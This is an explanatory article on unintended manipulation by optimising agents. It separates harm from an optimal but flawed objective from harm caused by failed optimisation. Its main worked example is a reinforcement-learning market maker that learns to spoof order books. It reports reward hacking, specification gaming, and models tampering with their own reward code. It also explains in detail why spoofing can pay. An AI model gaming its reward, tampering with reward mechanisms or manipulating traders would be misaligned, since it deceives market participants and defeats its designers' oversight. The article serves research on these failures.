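# Unintended manipulation by optimising agents: harm from the best policy and harm from failed optimisation

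## Two ways a learning agent can cause harm nobody intended

Unintended manipulation happens when a learning algorithm manipulates people or markets though its designer never asked it to. Researchers have studied it in financial trading, online pricing, chatbots and recommender systems. The algorithm may cause harm because it performs its assigned task very well or because it performs it badly, and the two cases need different explanations.

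Suppose two firms make markets in the same share, which means they offer both to buy and to sell it and earn the gap between the two prices. Each firm uses software that learns from experience to set its quotes, and each designer hopes for a steady income from honest quotes. One firm's software learns that it can increase its profits by posting a large order to buy when it has shares to sell. Other traders take the order for real demand and start buying. The software sells to them and cancels the large order. The other firm trained its software on too little data, so its quotes jump about for no reason. It loses money on most days and disrupts trading for everyone who relies on its prices.

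Neither designer wanted the result. But if both firms trained their software for longer, the erratic market maker would probably improve, while the manipulative one would get better at manipulating.

### Objectives, policies and learning

The *stated objective* is the quantity that the designer sets a learner to maximise, such as trading profit minus a penalty for risk. The *intended objective* is what the designer or society wants, including limits that the stated objective leaves out. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes those limits as an implicit "without doing anything bad" that could be added to every objective, but the learner never receives that addition.

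A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected total reward under the stated objective in a given environment. *Optimisation failure* means a learner settles on a policy that scores worse on the stated objective than another policy it could have learned.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward; actions followed by more reward become more likely. Later rewards count too, usually at a discount, so an action that earns nothing now can still score well for what it sets up. Q-learning, probably the most common method of the kind that needs no model of its surroundings, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of action a in situation s. If the estimates are right, and the agent acts on them, they satisfy

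Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the situation that comes next, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. After every step the algorithm nudges its estimate towards the right-hand side. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it takes a random one, which is how it finds out about actions that looked poor at first. Nothing in this procedure requires any idea of what an order means to other traders. If a large buy order at one moment tends to precede a profitable sale at the next, the estimate for the large buy order goes up.

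### The order book and how a spoof works

Most of the trading examples take place in a *limit order book*, the public list of untraded offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Each offer on the list is a *limit order*. A *market order* trades at once against the best offer there. The *spread* is the gap between the best bid, which is the highest price anyone offers to pay, and the best ask, which is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. A market maker keeps limit orders on both sides and earns the spread when a buyer and a seller each trade with it. Between those trades it carries *inventory*, the shares it has bought and not yet sold (or has sold and must still buy back), and it loses money if the price moves in the wrong direction. *Price impact* is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, with buying tending to push the price up and selling tending to push it down.

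The order book is public, so traders search it for clues. When far more volume is waiting to buy than to sell, many expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this effect on Nasdaq in April 2023. An offer to sell Apple shares at the best ask had about a 10% chance of trading within one second when sell orders dominated the best prices, and about a 19% chance when buy orders did.

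A market maker with shares to sell therefore gains from a book that looks full of buyers, and one large buy order can produce that look. *Spoofing* is posting orders that give a false picture of demand or supply in order to trade on the other side. Legal definitions also require an intent to cancel. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), an Oxford thesis that extends the same work, instead limits the term to cases where the trader prefers the large order not to trade. This excludes cases where the market maker does better if the large order trades, because the tilted book then lets it unwind the new position quickly at a profit. The thesis calls both patterns "quote-based manipulation".

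### Harm from the best policy and harm from failed optimisation

Cartea and colleagues draw this distinction in their introduction. Their market maker delegates its decisions to a learning algorithm that can place small or large limit orders, place market orders, or do nothing. None of these actions is a spoof by itself, but a large order on one side followed by a limit order on the other can be. Under certain market conditions, that sequence is the best way to maximise the objective the market maker set, so the spoofing is "unintentional, but it is the best course of action". They distinguish this from the behaviour of an algorithm that fails to optimise, which varies from case to case and depends on assumptions specific to that algorithm.

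Harm from the best policy depends on the objective and the environment together, so an analyst can work it out without examining the learner. That is why Cartea and colleagues can state conditions for any algorithm that finds an optimal strategy of the type they study. In their model, for example, a market maker with a heavy enough penalty on inventory never learns to spoof, because the large order it would place to spoof might trade and leave it holding more shares. Harm from failed optimisation depends on things like how long training ran, how much the learner experimented and where its estimates started. Two learners with the same objective can go wrong in unrelated ways, or only one of them may go wrong. Some causes, such as having too little data or settling too early on a mediocre policy, are common to many algorithms, but an analyst still needs to know about the learner to predict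 what it will do.

The idea is older than its use in finance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. The designer may write down an objective that causes harm when maximised, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Or the objective may be correct, and the harm comes from poor training data or a model too simple for the job. In an intermediate case, the designer can recognise good behaviour but frequent checks are impractical. The phrase about perfect learning suggests a thought experiment, which is to imagine the learner improving without end and ask whether the harm goes away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same concern to catastrophic risk, under the heading "Successful Optimization as the Source of Failure".

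A little notation shows how the two kinds of harm combine. Let W(π) measure how well a policy π serves the intended objective. Write π_good for the best policy by that measure, π* for the policy that is optimal under the stated objective, and π_learned for the policy that the learner actually reached. Then

W(π_good) − W(π_learned) = [W(π_good) − W(π*)] + [W(π*) − W(π_learned)]

The left-hand bracket is the harm from a bad objective, which is never negative. Harm from bad learning, the right-hand bracket, can be negative because if the optimal policy is to spoof, a learner that fails to discover spoofing may do less damage than a good one. Poor optimisation protects the market in that case, and installing a better algorithm would remove the protection.

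### Three meanings of "unintended"

People would call both market makers' conduct unintended, but the word conflates at least three questions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides the concepts for separating them.

Neither market maker's designer wanted the behaviour, so it was unintended in the everyday sense, which concerns what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues add that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems' behaviour is hard to predict.

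Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This test makes no claim about minds, but it is still hard to apply, and whether a trading program counts as having intent may depend on which definition is used. Carroll and colleagues review two others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and its own utilities. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate nearly meets this definition, if one treats a table of estimates as a model of the world. Ashton also requires the system to foresee the result of its action, and it is hard to find foresight in a table of averages. A language model that writes out a plan to mislead a buyer would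 be a much clearer case of intent.

Harm from the best policy differs from harm from failed optimisation in whether the objective rewards the harmful behaviour. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive. Informally, a behaviour has an incentive if it increases the reward that the system receives during training. This is where the two market makers first differ, since spoofing raised the reward of the manipulative one and erratic quoting lowered the reward of the other. One can tell whether a behaviour is rewarded without determining what goes on inside the agent.

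A system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, because it had limited data, too little training or too little capacity, or because it got stuck at a local optimum, meaning a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. A system can also manipulate without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues mention the extreme case of a program with random initial settings that happens to manipulate. A more realistic case is a language model that learns to manipulate by imitating human writing. The cause is then the training data, so finding it requires examining the whole training set-up and not just the objective function. Evidence that an agent manipulates therefore does not show that it learned to do so from a profit target.

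### Neighbouring terms and mixed cases

Alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, has its own terms for the ways unintended harm arises. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses *reward misspecification* to mean that the objective function does not fully capture the behaviour the designer wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines *specification gaming* as behaviour that exploits loopholes to satisfy the literal specification of a goal without achieving the intended outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a learner competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations, even though the specification was correct.

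Reward misspecification is a fault in the objective, and specification gaming is behaviour that exploits it, so both belong with harm from the best policy. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to place. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers then paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. By the definition above, this is an optimisation failure, because a better-scoring policy was available in the new environment. Yet the agent still steered around obstacles as skilfully as before. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which lowered its score less than following the wrong bot did. Skilful, purposeful-looking behaviour is therefore weak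 evidence that the stated objective rewards it.

Harm can also have both causes. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a designer may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise even that goal badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment with both causes. Models that had learned minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally later tampered with the code that set their own reward.

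A possible example from trading comes from Tsaknaki and colleagues. They trained an agent in a simulated market where a trader can buy shares, sell the same number back, and make an expected profit purely from its own price impact. In the calmest market they tried, the agent made a statistically significant profit from this manipulation, but on average it earned only about a fifth as much as the best strategy they could compute with full knowledge of the market. However, their printed reward formula has the opposite sign to trading cash flow, so it credits the agent for buying, and they connect the agent's habit of buying first with the form of that reward. If the formula is correct as printed, the agent's stated objective was not trading profit, and its shortfall against the most profitable strategy does not measure how badly it optimised.

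## What theory says about objectives whose best policy is harmful

Invented numbers for the two market makers show how the two kinds of harm add up. Suppose honest trading earns a profit of 10 and harms nobody, spoofing earns 14 and does harm worth 9, and erratic quoting loses 5 and does harm worth 6. The stated objective is profit, and W, the value under the intended objective, is profit less harm. Honest trading is π_good, with W = 10, and spoofing is π*, with W = 14 − 9 = 5. The *objective gap* is W(π_good) − W(π*), and the *optimisation gap* is W(π*) − W(π_learned). The objective gap is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, whatever the learner does.

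| What the learner does | Profit | Harm | W | Objective gap | Optimisation gap | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofs | 14 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Quotes erratically | −5 | 6 | −11 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Trades honestly, never having discovered spoofing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The erratic learner does worst, and most of its shortfall comes from bad learning. The honest learner also fails at its task, earning 10 out of a possible 14, but this failure exactly cancels the fault in the objective.

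If the erratic learner trains for longer and learns honest quoting first and spoofing later, its profit rises from −5 to 10 to 14, while W rises from −11 to 10 and then falls to 5. A designer who stopped checking after the first improvement would conclude that more profit meant a better market.

### When a higher reward can never hurt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out that later fall. *Reward hacking* is their name for what happens when optimising a flawed stated objective leads to poor results on the intended one. They call two objectives *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, exists for which

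J_stated(π′) > J_stated(π) but J_intended(π′) < J_intended(π)

where J is expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the objectives are *unhackable*, and no improvement on the stated objective can reduce intended value. Profit ranks spoofing above honest trading and W ranks it below, so profit and W are hackable. Strike spoofing from the list of policies and the two agree.

Their main result is that useful unhackable pairs do not exist if an agent can randomise freely among its actions. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation, on average and with later visits discounted. Expected reward is the sum of these visit counts weighted by the rewards, so each objective corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. If two objectives point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust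 every probability can make that change. Two objectives can therefore be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same value. The same result holds among policies close to the best one.

Hackability is easier to avoid with a finite list of policies, since the damaging small change may lead to a policy that is not on the list. Skalse and colleagues proved that every intended objective then has an unhackable alternative that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from their proof: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. But the theorem guarantees only that such an objective exists, and the designer may well have written down a different one.

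This theory bears less directly on harm from the best policy than it first appears to, because a pair of rewards can be hackable even when the same policy is best under both. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the stated reward is 1 for each. The pair is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more stated reward than cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen alone is worth more. Yet the best policy under either reward is to clean all three rooms, so the objective gap is zero and the robot does the wrong thing only if it stops partway.

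Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict definition because learners often settle on suboptimal policies. They acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues' theorems also cover only finite environments, with rewards that depend on the current situation and action.

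Even with a perfect reward, an agent can go wrong in a similar way if it plans using a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable when some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Every such case has a counterpart in reward hacking, but with a faulty model, even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee of safety. For example, a trading agent that learns in a simulated market may find a policy that is the best one in the simulator but a poor one on the exchange. The same behaviour then counts as successful optimisation in the simulator and as failed optimisation on the exchange.

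### Objectives that leave something out

Hackability means that a reversal exists somewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the agent must end up in a bad state. In its model, people value every attribute of the world, but the stated objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent may take any route, but it eventually maximises the stated objective.

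Their condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set.) When the condition holds, an agent optimising any objective that omits an attribute will drive utility down to any given level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. When the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

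The model's example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is set at 5. If the stated objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it by setting those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. If the system starts with all its resources split evenly between diversity and well-being and shifts them smoothly to revenue and engagement, utility rises from 14.1 to 20 and then falls back to 14.1. It falls no further because, in this formula, a negative attribute uses up resources just as a positive one does. Harm can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute has no lower limit. The damage from spoofing is probably limited, since traders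 who lose money often enough can ignore the order book or leave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this harm. One is to stop the agent from changing the attributes its objective omits, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the objective as the agent works, which guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it.

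Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest stated reward. They compare it with two kinds of ignorance. A robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. A catastrophe, in their terms, is any result below a safety threshold set between those two. To stay above it, the stated objective must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

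information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the distance between the safety threshold and what an agent achieves by skilfully pursuing an arbitrary reward. In a complicated world p is very small, so the requirement is very large.

Under these conditions random behaviour is safe, and the harm comes from competent optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, given even a little information about what the designer wants, some stated objective does better than ignorance, provided optimisation is limited by the right amount. The honest trader in the table is a small example, since it avoided harm by failing to discover spoofing. The weak point is the assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. An extension lets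 the agent generalise within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them. Human preferences have far more structure than that, so the size of the bound is hard to take literally.

### Why influence over other people pays

In a spoof, the trader's orders change what other people believe about demand. Its objective leaves out those beliefs, but its profit depends on them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, identify such cases with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and everything relevant in between, and with arrows that show what affects what. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its ability to change that variable affects its reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

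Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose posts change a user's opinions, which in turn change what the user clicks on. In spoofing, the order changes other traders' beliefs, which move the price and so produce the profit. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the prediction based on the user's original tastes, so that changing the user's opinions earns it nothing.

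The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether acting on it would hurt anyone. The arrows are the same whether the agent informs a trader or deceives one. The analyst must also already know the causal structure. The theorem covers a single decision, though choosing a whole policy can count as one.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the diagnosis into a training method. The method is for parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One example is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately. The method rewards an agent as if the delicate variable had changed only as it would have under some default behaviour. In a toy test, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path worth 1, or by a short path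 worth 10 that a person is blocking. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent takes the long path, but will use the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

The result was less clear-cut in the second test, a simulated recommender system. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, because even random recommendations change those tastes in the simulation. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only where accidental influence does little damage.

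This method would be hard to apply to market making, because a market maker earns its income from other traders' responses to its quotes. An objective that ignored every response would leave almost nothing to reward. The designer would have to count the trades that result from the quotes but ignore how the quotes shift traders' beliefs, which would require a simulator that can separate the two effects.

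Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied why some learners act on an incentive and others don't. They call an incentive *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and training. To test which learners reveal an incentive, they built a game in which an agent plays against its previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. They set the discount factor γ to zero, so only the current round counted and defecting was always optimal.

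A simple learner defected. With population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, agents in large populations often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but the selection step had picked out agents that did well over several rounds.

Q-learning, with no selection step, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. This learner mostly repeats its last move, so a cooperative move usually follows another one, and the learner credits the present move with a reward that the previous one produced. Under the stated objective this is an optimisation failure, because defecting always gives more reward in the present round. To an observer, the agent would look as if it were giving up present reward to get more later.

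### What happens as agents become more capable

If the best policy is harmful, a stronger learner should score higher on the stated objective and lower on the intended one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They then made the agents stronger, mostly by enlarging their networks, but also through longer training, finer control or better observations. Scores on the intended objective fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those they fell suddenly as the agents' behaviour changed.

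In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the passengers stuck. In most of the cases studied, the rewarded measure and the intended one were positively correlated, so checking for a correlation offers little protection.

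The other four cases showed no such harm, and in one of them the better players did better on both measures. The number of harmful cases also depends on the researchers' choice of intended objective. In the insulin task, stronger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar further, but they counted as worse because the treatment cost more.

Later research on language models disagrees about whether reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities". By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden coding tests, though even the strongest still had a gap. In the test environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared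 only above a certain model size, and only in models that could also reason about the evaluator when probed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, but it reports that within one family, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because skill at a task is different from training pressure towards a reward. A weak model may be able to pass the visible tests only with brittle patches, while a better one can write the real program and relies less on such patches. *SpecBench* therefore partly measures inability, which shrinks as models improve. The DeepSeek comparison is closer to Pan and colleagues' question, since it varies the amount of reward training within one model family. It agrees with their result, but it covers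 only one pair of models under one protocol.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the related question of whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically. It splits error into squared bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In a synthetic task, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew, which counts against the view that capable systems steadily pursue a wrong goal. But a learner stuck on a bad policy can also make the same mistake every time, so bias is not the same as the objective gap. A high share of variance is therefore better evidence of failed optimisation than a high share of bias is of a harmful objective.

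### When the reward was correct

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal even though the training reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes such failures to training in which several goals fit the rewards equally well.

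A well-trained agent of this kind has almost no shortfall from either gap during training. If the coin is then moved, the objective gap remains zero but the optimisation gap becomes large. Training with the coin in many different places would probably help, but rewriting the reward would not, because nothing was wrong with it.

Harm is harder to attribute to either the best policy or failed optimisation when an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The classification depends on what counts as the stated objective, because tampering is excellent optimisation of the number that the mechanism reports but poor optimisation of whatever that number was supposed to measure.

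### Whether trained systems maximise reward at all

Theorems about the best policy would matter little if trained systems were nothing like reward maximisers. There is a serious argument that trained systems need not maximise reward. During training, reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it, but the finished system need not represent reward or act to get more of it in a new situation. It keeps the habits that happened to be rewarded. The agent that ran past the coin fits this description well, and so does a trading program that never tried a large order and so never learned what effect one could have.

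The objection most weakens results that assume an optimal agent, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, Marklund and colleagues' bound, and the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive. It weakens Skalse and colleagues' account less, because that account concerns only whether increasing reward can reduce value and makes no assumption about where the learner stops.

A system can learn to manipulate without wanting reward. A Q-learner, for example, can arrive at spoofing just by tracking what followed its past orders. Similarly, in Krueger and colleagues' experiment with population-based training, each learner trained only on the present round, but the selection step favoured agents that improved their own future.

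The fact that a system has not yet found the best policy also offers little reassurance, because a better optimiser may get closer to it. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running animal, a standard test for learning algorithms, that took up cartwheeling under a better optimiser. It beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

How close a learner comes to maximising its objective depends on the task. A language model has an immense range of possible actions and starts with behaviour learned from human text, so assuming that its policy is optimal is only a rough approximation. A market maker that chooses among a few kinds of order, and can practise in simulation for as long as its designer likes, comes much closer to an optimal policy.

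## A proof that spoofing can be a market maker's best policy

A market maker's problem is small enough to write down in full and solve, and Cartea and colleagues did so for a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. They proved that, for some levels of risk aversion, the best policy includes spoofing. They also found that the market conditions the proof requires occur on Nasdaq. The proof's relevance to real trading depends on how well the model fits the market.

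### The model

The market maker acts at regular intervals, which Cartea and colleagues set at five seconds, one second or half a second. At each step the algorithm observes the market maker's inventory, q, and the tilt of the order book. Inventory is a whole number of shares, up to some limit, and is negative when the market maker has sold shares that it must still buy back. The tilt comes from the volume imbalance

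ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number waiting at the best ask. The book is *buy-heavy* if ω is above 1/3, *sell-heavy* if it is below −1/3, and *neutral* in between.

The algorithm then takes one of seven actions:

- post a small limit order to buy one share at the best bid, or to sell one at the best ask (two actions);
- post a large limit order to buy, or to sell, at those same prices (two actions);
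- buy, or sell, one share with a market order (two actions);
- do nothing.

A limit order that has not traded by the next step expires. The 2023 preprint defines spoofing as a sequence of actions rather than a single action on the list. The market maker places a large limit order on one side of the book, then a limit order on the other side at the next step.

A market order always changes inventory by one share. A limit order changes it only if it *fills*, meaning it trades before it expires, and the chance of filling depends on the tilt when the market maker posts it. After a small order, a market order or no order, the tilt changes at random, at rates that Cartea and colleagues estimated from market data. After a large buy order, the book is always buy-heavy at the next step, and after a large sell order, it is always sell-heavy.

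At most one share of a large order can fill, so a large buy order and a small one have the same chance of filling and bring the same immediate reward. They differ only in their effect on the order book.

The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α × (inventory after the step)²

where α measures the market maker's aversion to inventory risk. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, h, because it buys below the midpoint of the two best prices or sells above it. A market order costs h. The midpoint is equally likely to move up or down, so holding shares earns nothing on average and the penalty makes it costly. The algorithm maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. One equation in the preprint has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the market maker for hoarding shares. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating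 Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, give the correct minus sign.

### How risk aversion changes the best order

Suppose the market maker holds shares. Doing nothing is never its best action, because a small sell order costs nothing if it fails and brings in money and reduces risk if it fills. Buying with a market order is worse than doing nothing. That leaves five actions, and as α rises the best one moves through them in this order:

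small buy → large buy → large sell → small sell → market sell

At the left-hand end, the market maker has little concern about risk and just wants another trade, while at the right-hand end it pays h to sell a share immediately. A large buy comes after a small buy in the sequence because it leaves a buy-heavy book, which makes the next sell order more likely to fill. This matters more when the market maker is keener to sell. The sequence for a market maker that owes shares is the mirror image.

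The best action changes at certain values of α, called *cutoffs*, which depend on the inventory and the tilt. Some cutoffs can be negative, and García Arenas adds that two can coincide. In either case, an action may never be the best one in that state. Spoofing is part of the best policy when the same value of α falls both in the range where a large buy is best in the present state and in the range where a sell limit order of either kind is best in the next state.

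The proof of this ordering has a weak step. It treats each action's value as a straight line in α, so that any two lines cross once. But an action's value includes the best play afterwards, and that play changes with α, so the lines have kinks and two of them could in principle cross again. The thesis's proof of the main theorem avoids this problem because it works with values of α close to zero.

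### A two-step example

Cartea and colleagues estimated how often a limit order for Apple shares at the best price would have filled within five seconds in April 2023.

| Book | Buy order fills | Sell order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.6210 | 0.4393 |
| Neutral | 0.5207 | 0.4782 |
| Buy-heavy | 0.4687 | 0.5819 |

A simplified case, not in the paper, shows how these numbers can make spoofing profitable. The market maker holds two shares and has two steps left. The order book is sell-heavy and stays that way unless a large buy order tilts it. Later rewards are not discounted.

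Take a large buy followed by a sell. The buy order fills with probability 0.6210, earning h and raising inventory to three, for a penalty of 9α. If it doesn't fill, inventory stays at two and the penalty is 4α. The first step is therefore worth

0.6210h − (0.6210 × 9 + 0.3790 × 4)α = 0.6210h − 7.105α

The book is now buy-heavy, so the sell order fills with probability 0.5819. The expected penalty is (0.5819 × 4 + 0.4181 × 9)α = 6.09α starting from three shares and (0.5819 × 1 + 0.4181 × 4)α = 2.25α starting from two. Weighted by the chance of each starting point, the expected penalty is 4.64α. The whole sequence is worth 1.2029h − 11.74α. The same method gives the value of the alternatives.

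| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Large buy, then sell | 1.2029h − 11.74α |
| Small buy, then sell | 1.0603h − 12.35α |
| Two small buys | 1.2420h − 18.09α |
| Sell, then buy | 1.0603h − 7.92α |
| Two sells | 0.8786h − 4.43α |

Two small buys earn the most from the spread but leave the most inventory. The large buy followed by a sell is the best plan when α is between about 0.006h and 0.037h. Two small buys do better below that range, and selling first does better above it. Letting the second order depend on whether the first one filled does not change the range.

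The comparison with a small buy followed by a sell isolates the effect of the tilt, because both plans buy and then sell, and both buy orders have the same chance of filling. The plan with the large order earns more and carries less risk because the buy-heavy book helps the sale.

Apple's spread averaged about 1.17 cents, so the winning range runs from roughly $0.00004 to $0.0002. These levels of risk aversion are plausible by the standards of Cartea and colleagues, who used 0.0001 and 0.00001 in their simulations.

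### The theorem

The theorem in the preprint rests on two conditions:

- C1: in a buy-heavy book, a buy order is less likely to fill than a sell order.
- C2: in a sell-heavy book, a sell order is less likely to fill than a buy order.

The proof also assumes that sell orders fill more often, and buy orders less often, as the book moves from sell-heavy to neutral to buy-heavy. If all this holds, there are values of α for which the best policy is to spoof when the market maker holds shares and the book is sell-heavy, and when it owes shares and the book is buy-heavy. In a neutral book, the best policy is to spoof in at least one of these two positions, holding shares or owing them.

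Cartea and colleagues found that C1 and C2 held for all six stocks they studied (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at all three intervals. They estimated the probabilities by placing imaginary one-share orders at the back of the queue and checking whether later trades would have reached them. For Apple at five seconds, C1 holds because 0.4687 is below 0.5819, and C2 holds because 0.4393 is below 0.6210.

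The result is easiest to understand when α is close to zero, because the market maker then mainly wants its orders to fill often. In a sell-heavy book it should buy, and if it does so with a large order, the next book will be buy-heavy, where it should sell. A large sell order then tilts the book back. By alternating large buy and sell orders, the market maker is always on the side where orders fill fastest, which gives it a modest advantage at every step. With the Apple estimates, it would trade on about 60% of five-second steps, against about 57% if it always chose the better side but used only small orders. At half-second steps, the figures are about 10.2% and 8.9%.

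The latest version of the theorem, in García Arenas's thesis, adds two conditions. Large orders must make the intended tilt more likely than it would otherwise be, and the two highest fill probabilities, for buying in a sell-heavy book and for selling in a buy-heavy one, must be close together. The thesis lists only Microsoft at half a second as failing the closeness condition, but recalculating from the thesis's estimates shows that Microsoft at one second and Apple at half a second fail it too. Tesla at one second misses the assumed ordering of buy probabilities by 0.0001, which is almost certainly noise.

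These failures only partly weaken the result. The closeness requirement ensures that spoofing pays in both directions, for a market maker that holds shares and for one that owes them. Without it, one of the two tilted books may be worth much more than the other. A large order is then the surest way to reach the better book, so spoofing still pays in one direction if α is small enough.

### Why the result covers any successful learner

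Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds an optimal policy based only on the current state. Standard theory shows that no policy using the full trading history can do better. It also shows that Q-learning and several other methods converge to such an optimal policy. The theorem describes the optimal policy, so it applies to every algorithm that finds it.

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only in the long run, and only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the environment's rules stay the same. Experimenting in a live market is expensive, so Cartea and colleagues expect firms to do most or all of their training offline, on a model of the market. The guarantee then applies to the best policy in that model. Experiments with trained agents are needed to show whether learners actually find manipulation.

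The model also has no term for other traders' losses, so the theorem can show that the best policy gives a false picture of demand but not how much harm this does.

### Two reasons to post the large order

A market maker with too many shares may want the large buy order to expire, since a fill would take it further from the inventory it wants. Or it may want the order to fill, so that it can quickly resell the share and earn the whole spread. In the two-step example, the plan is worth 1.5819h − 15.09α if the large buy fills and 0.5819h − 6.25α if it does not. The market maker is therefore better off with a fill whenever α is below about 0.113h, which includes the whole range where the plan is best.

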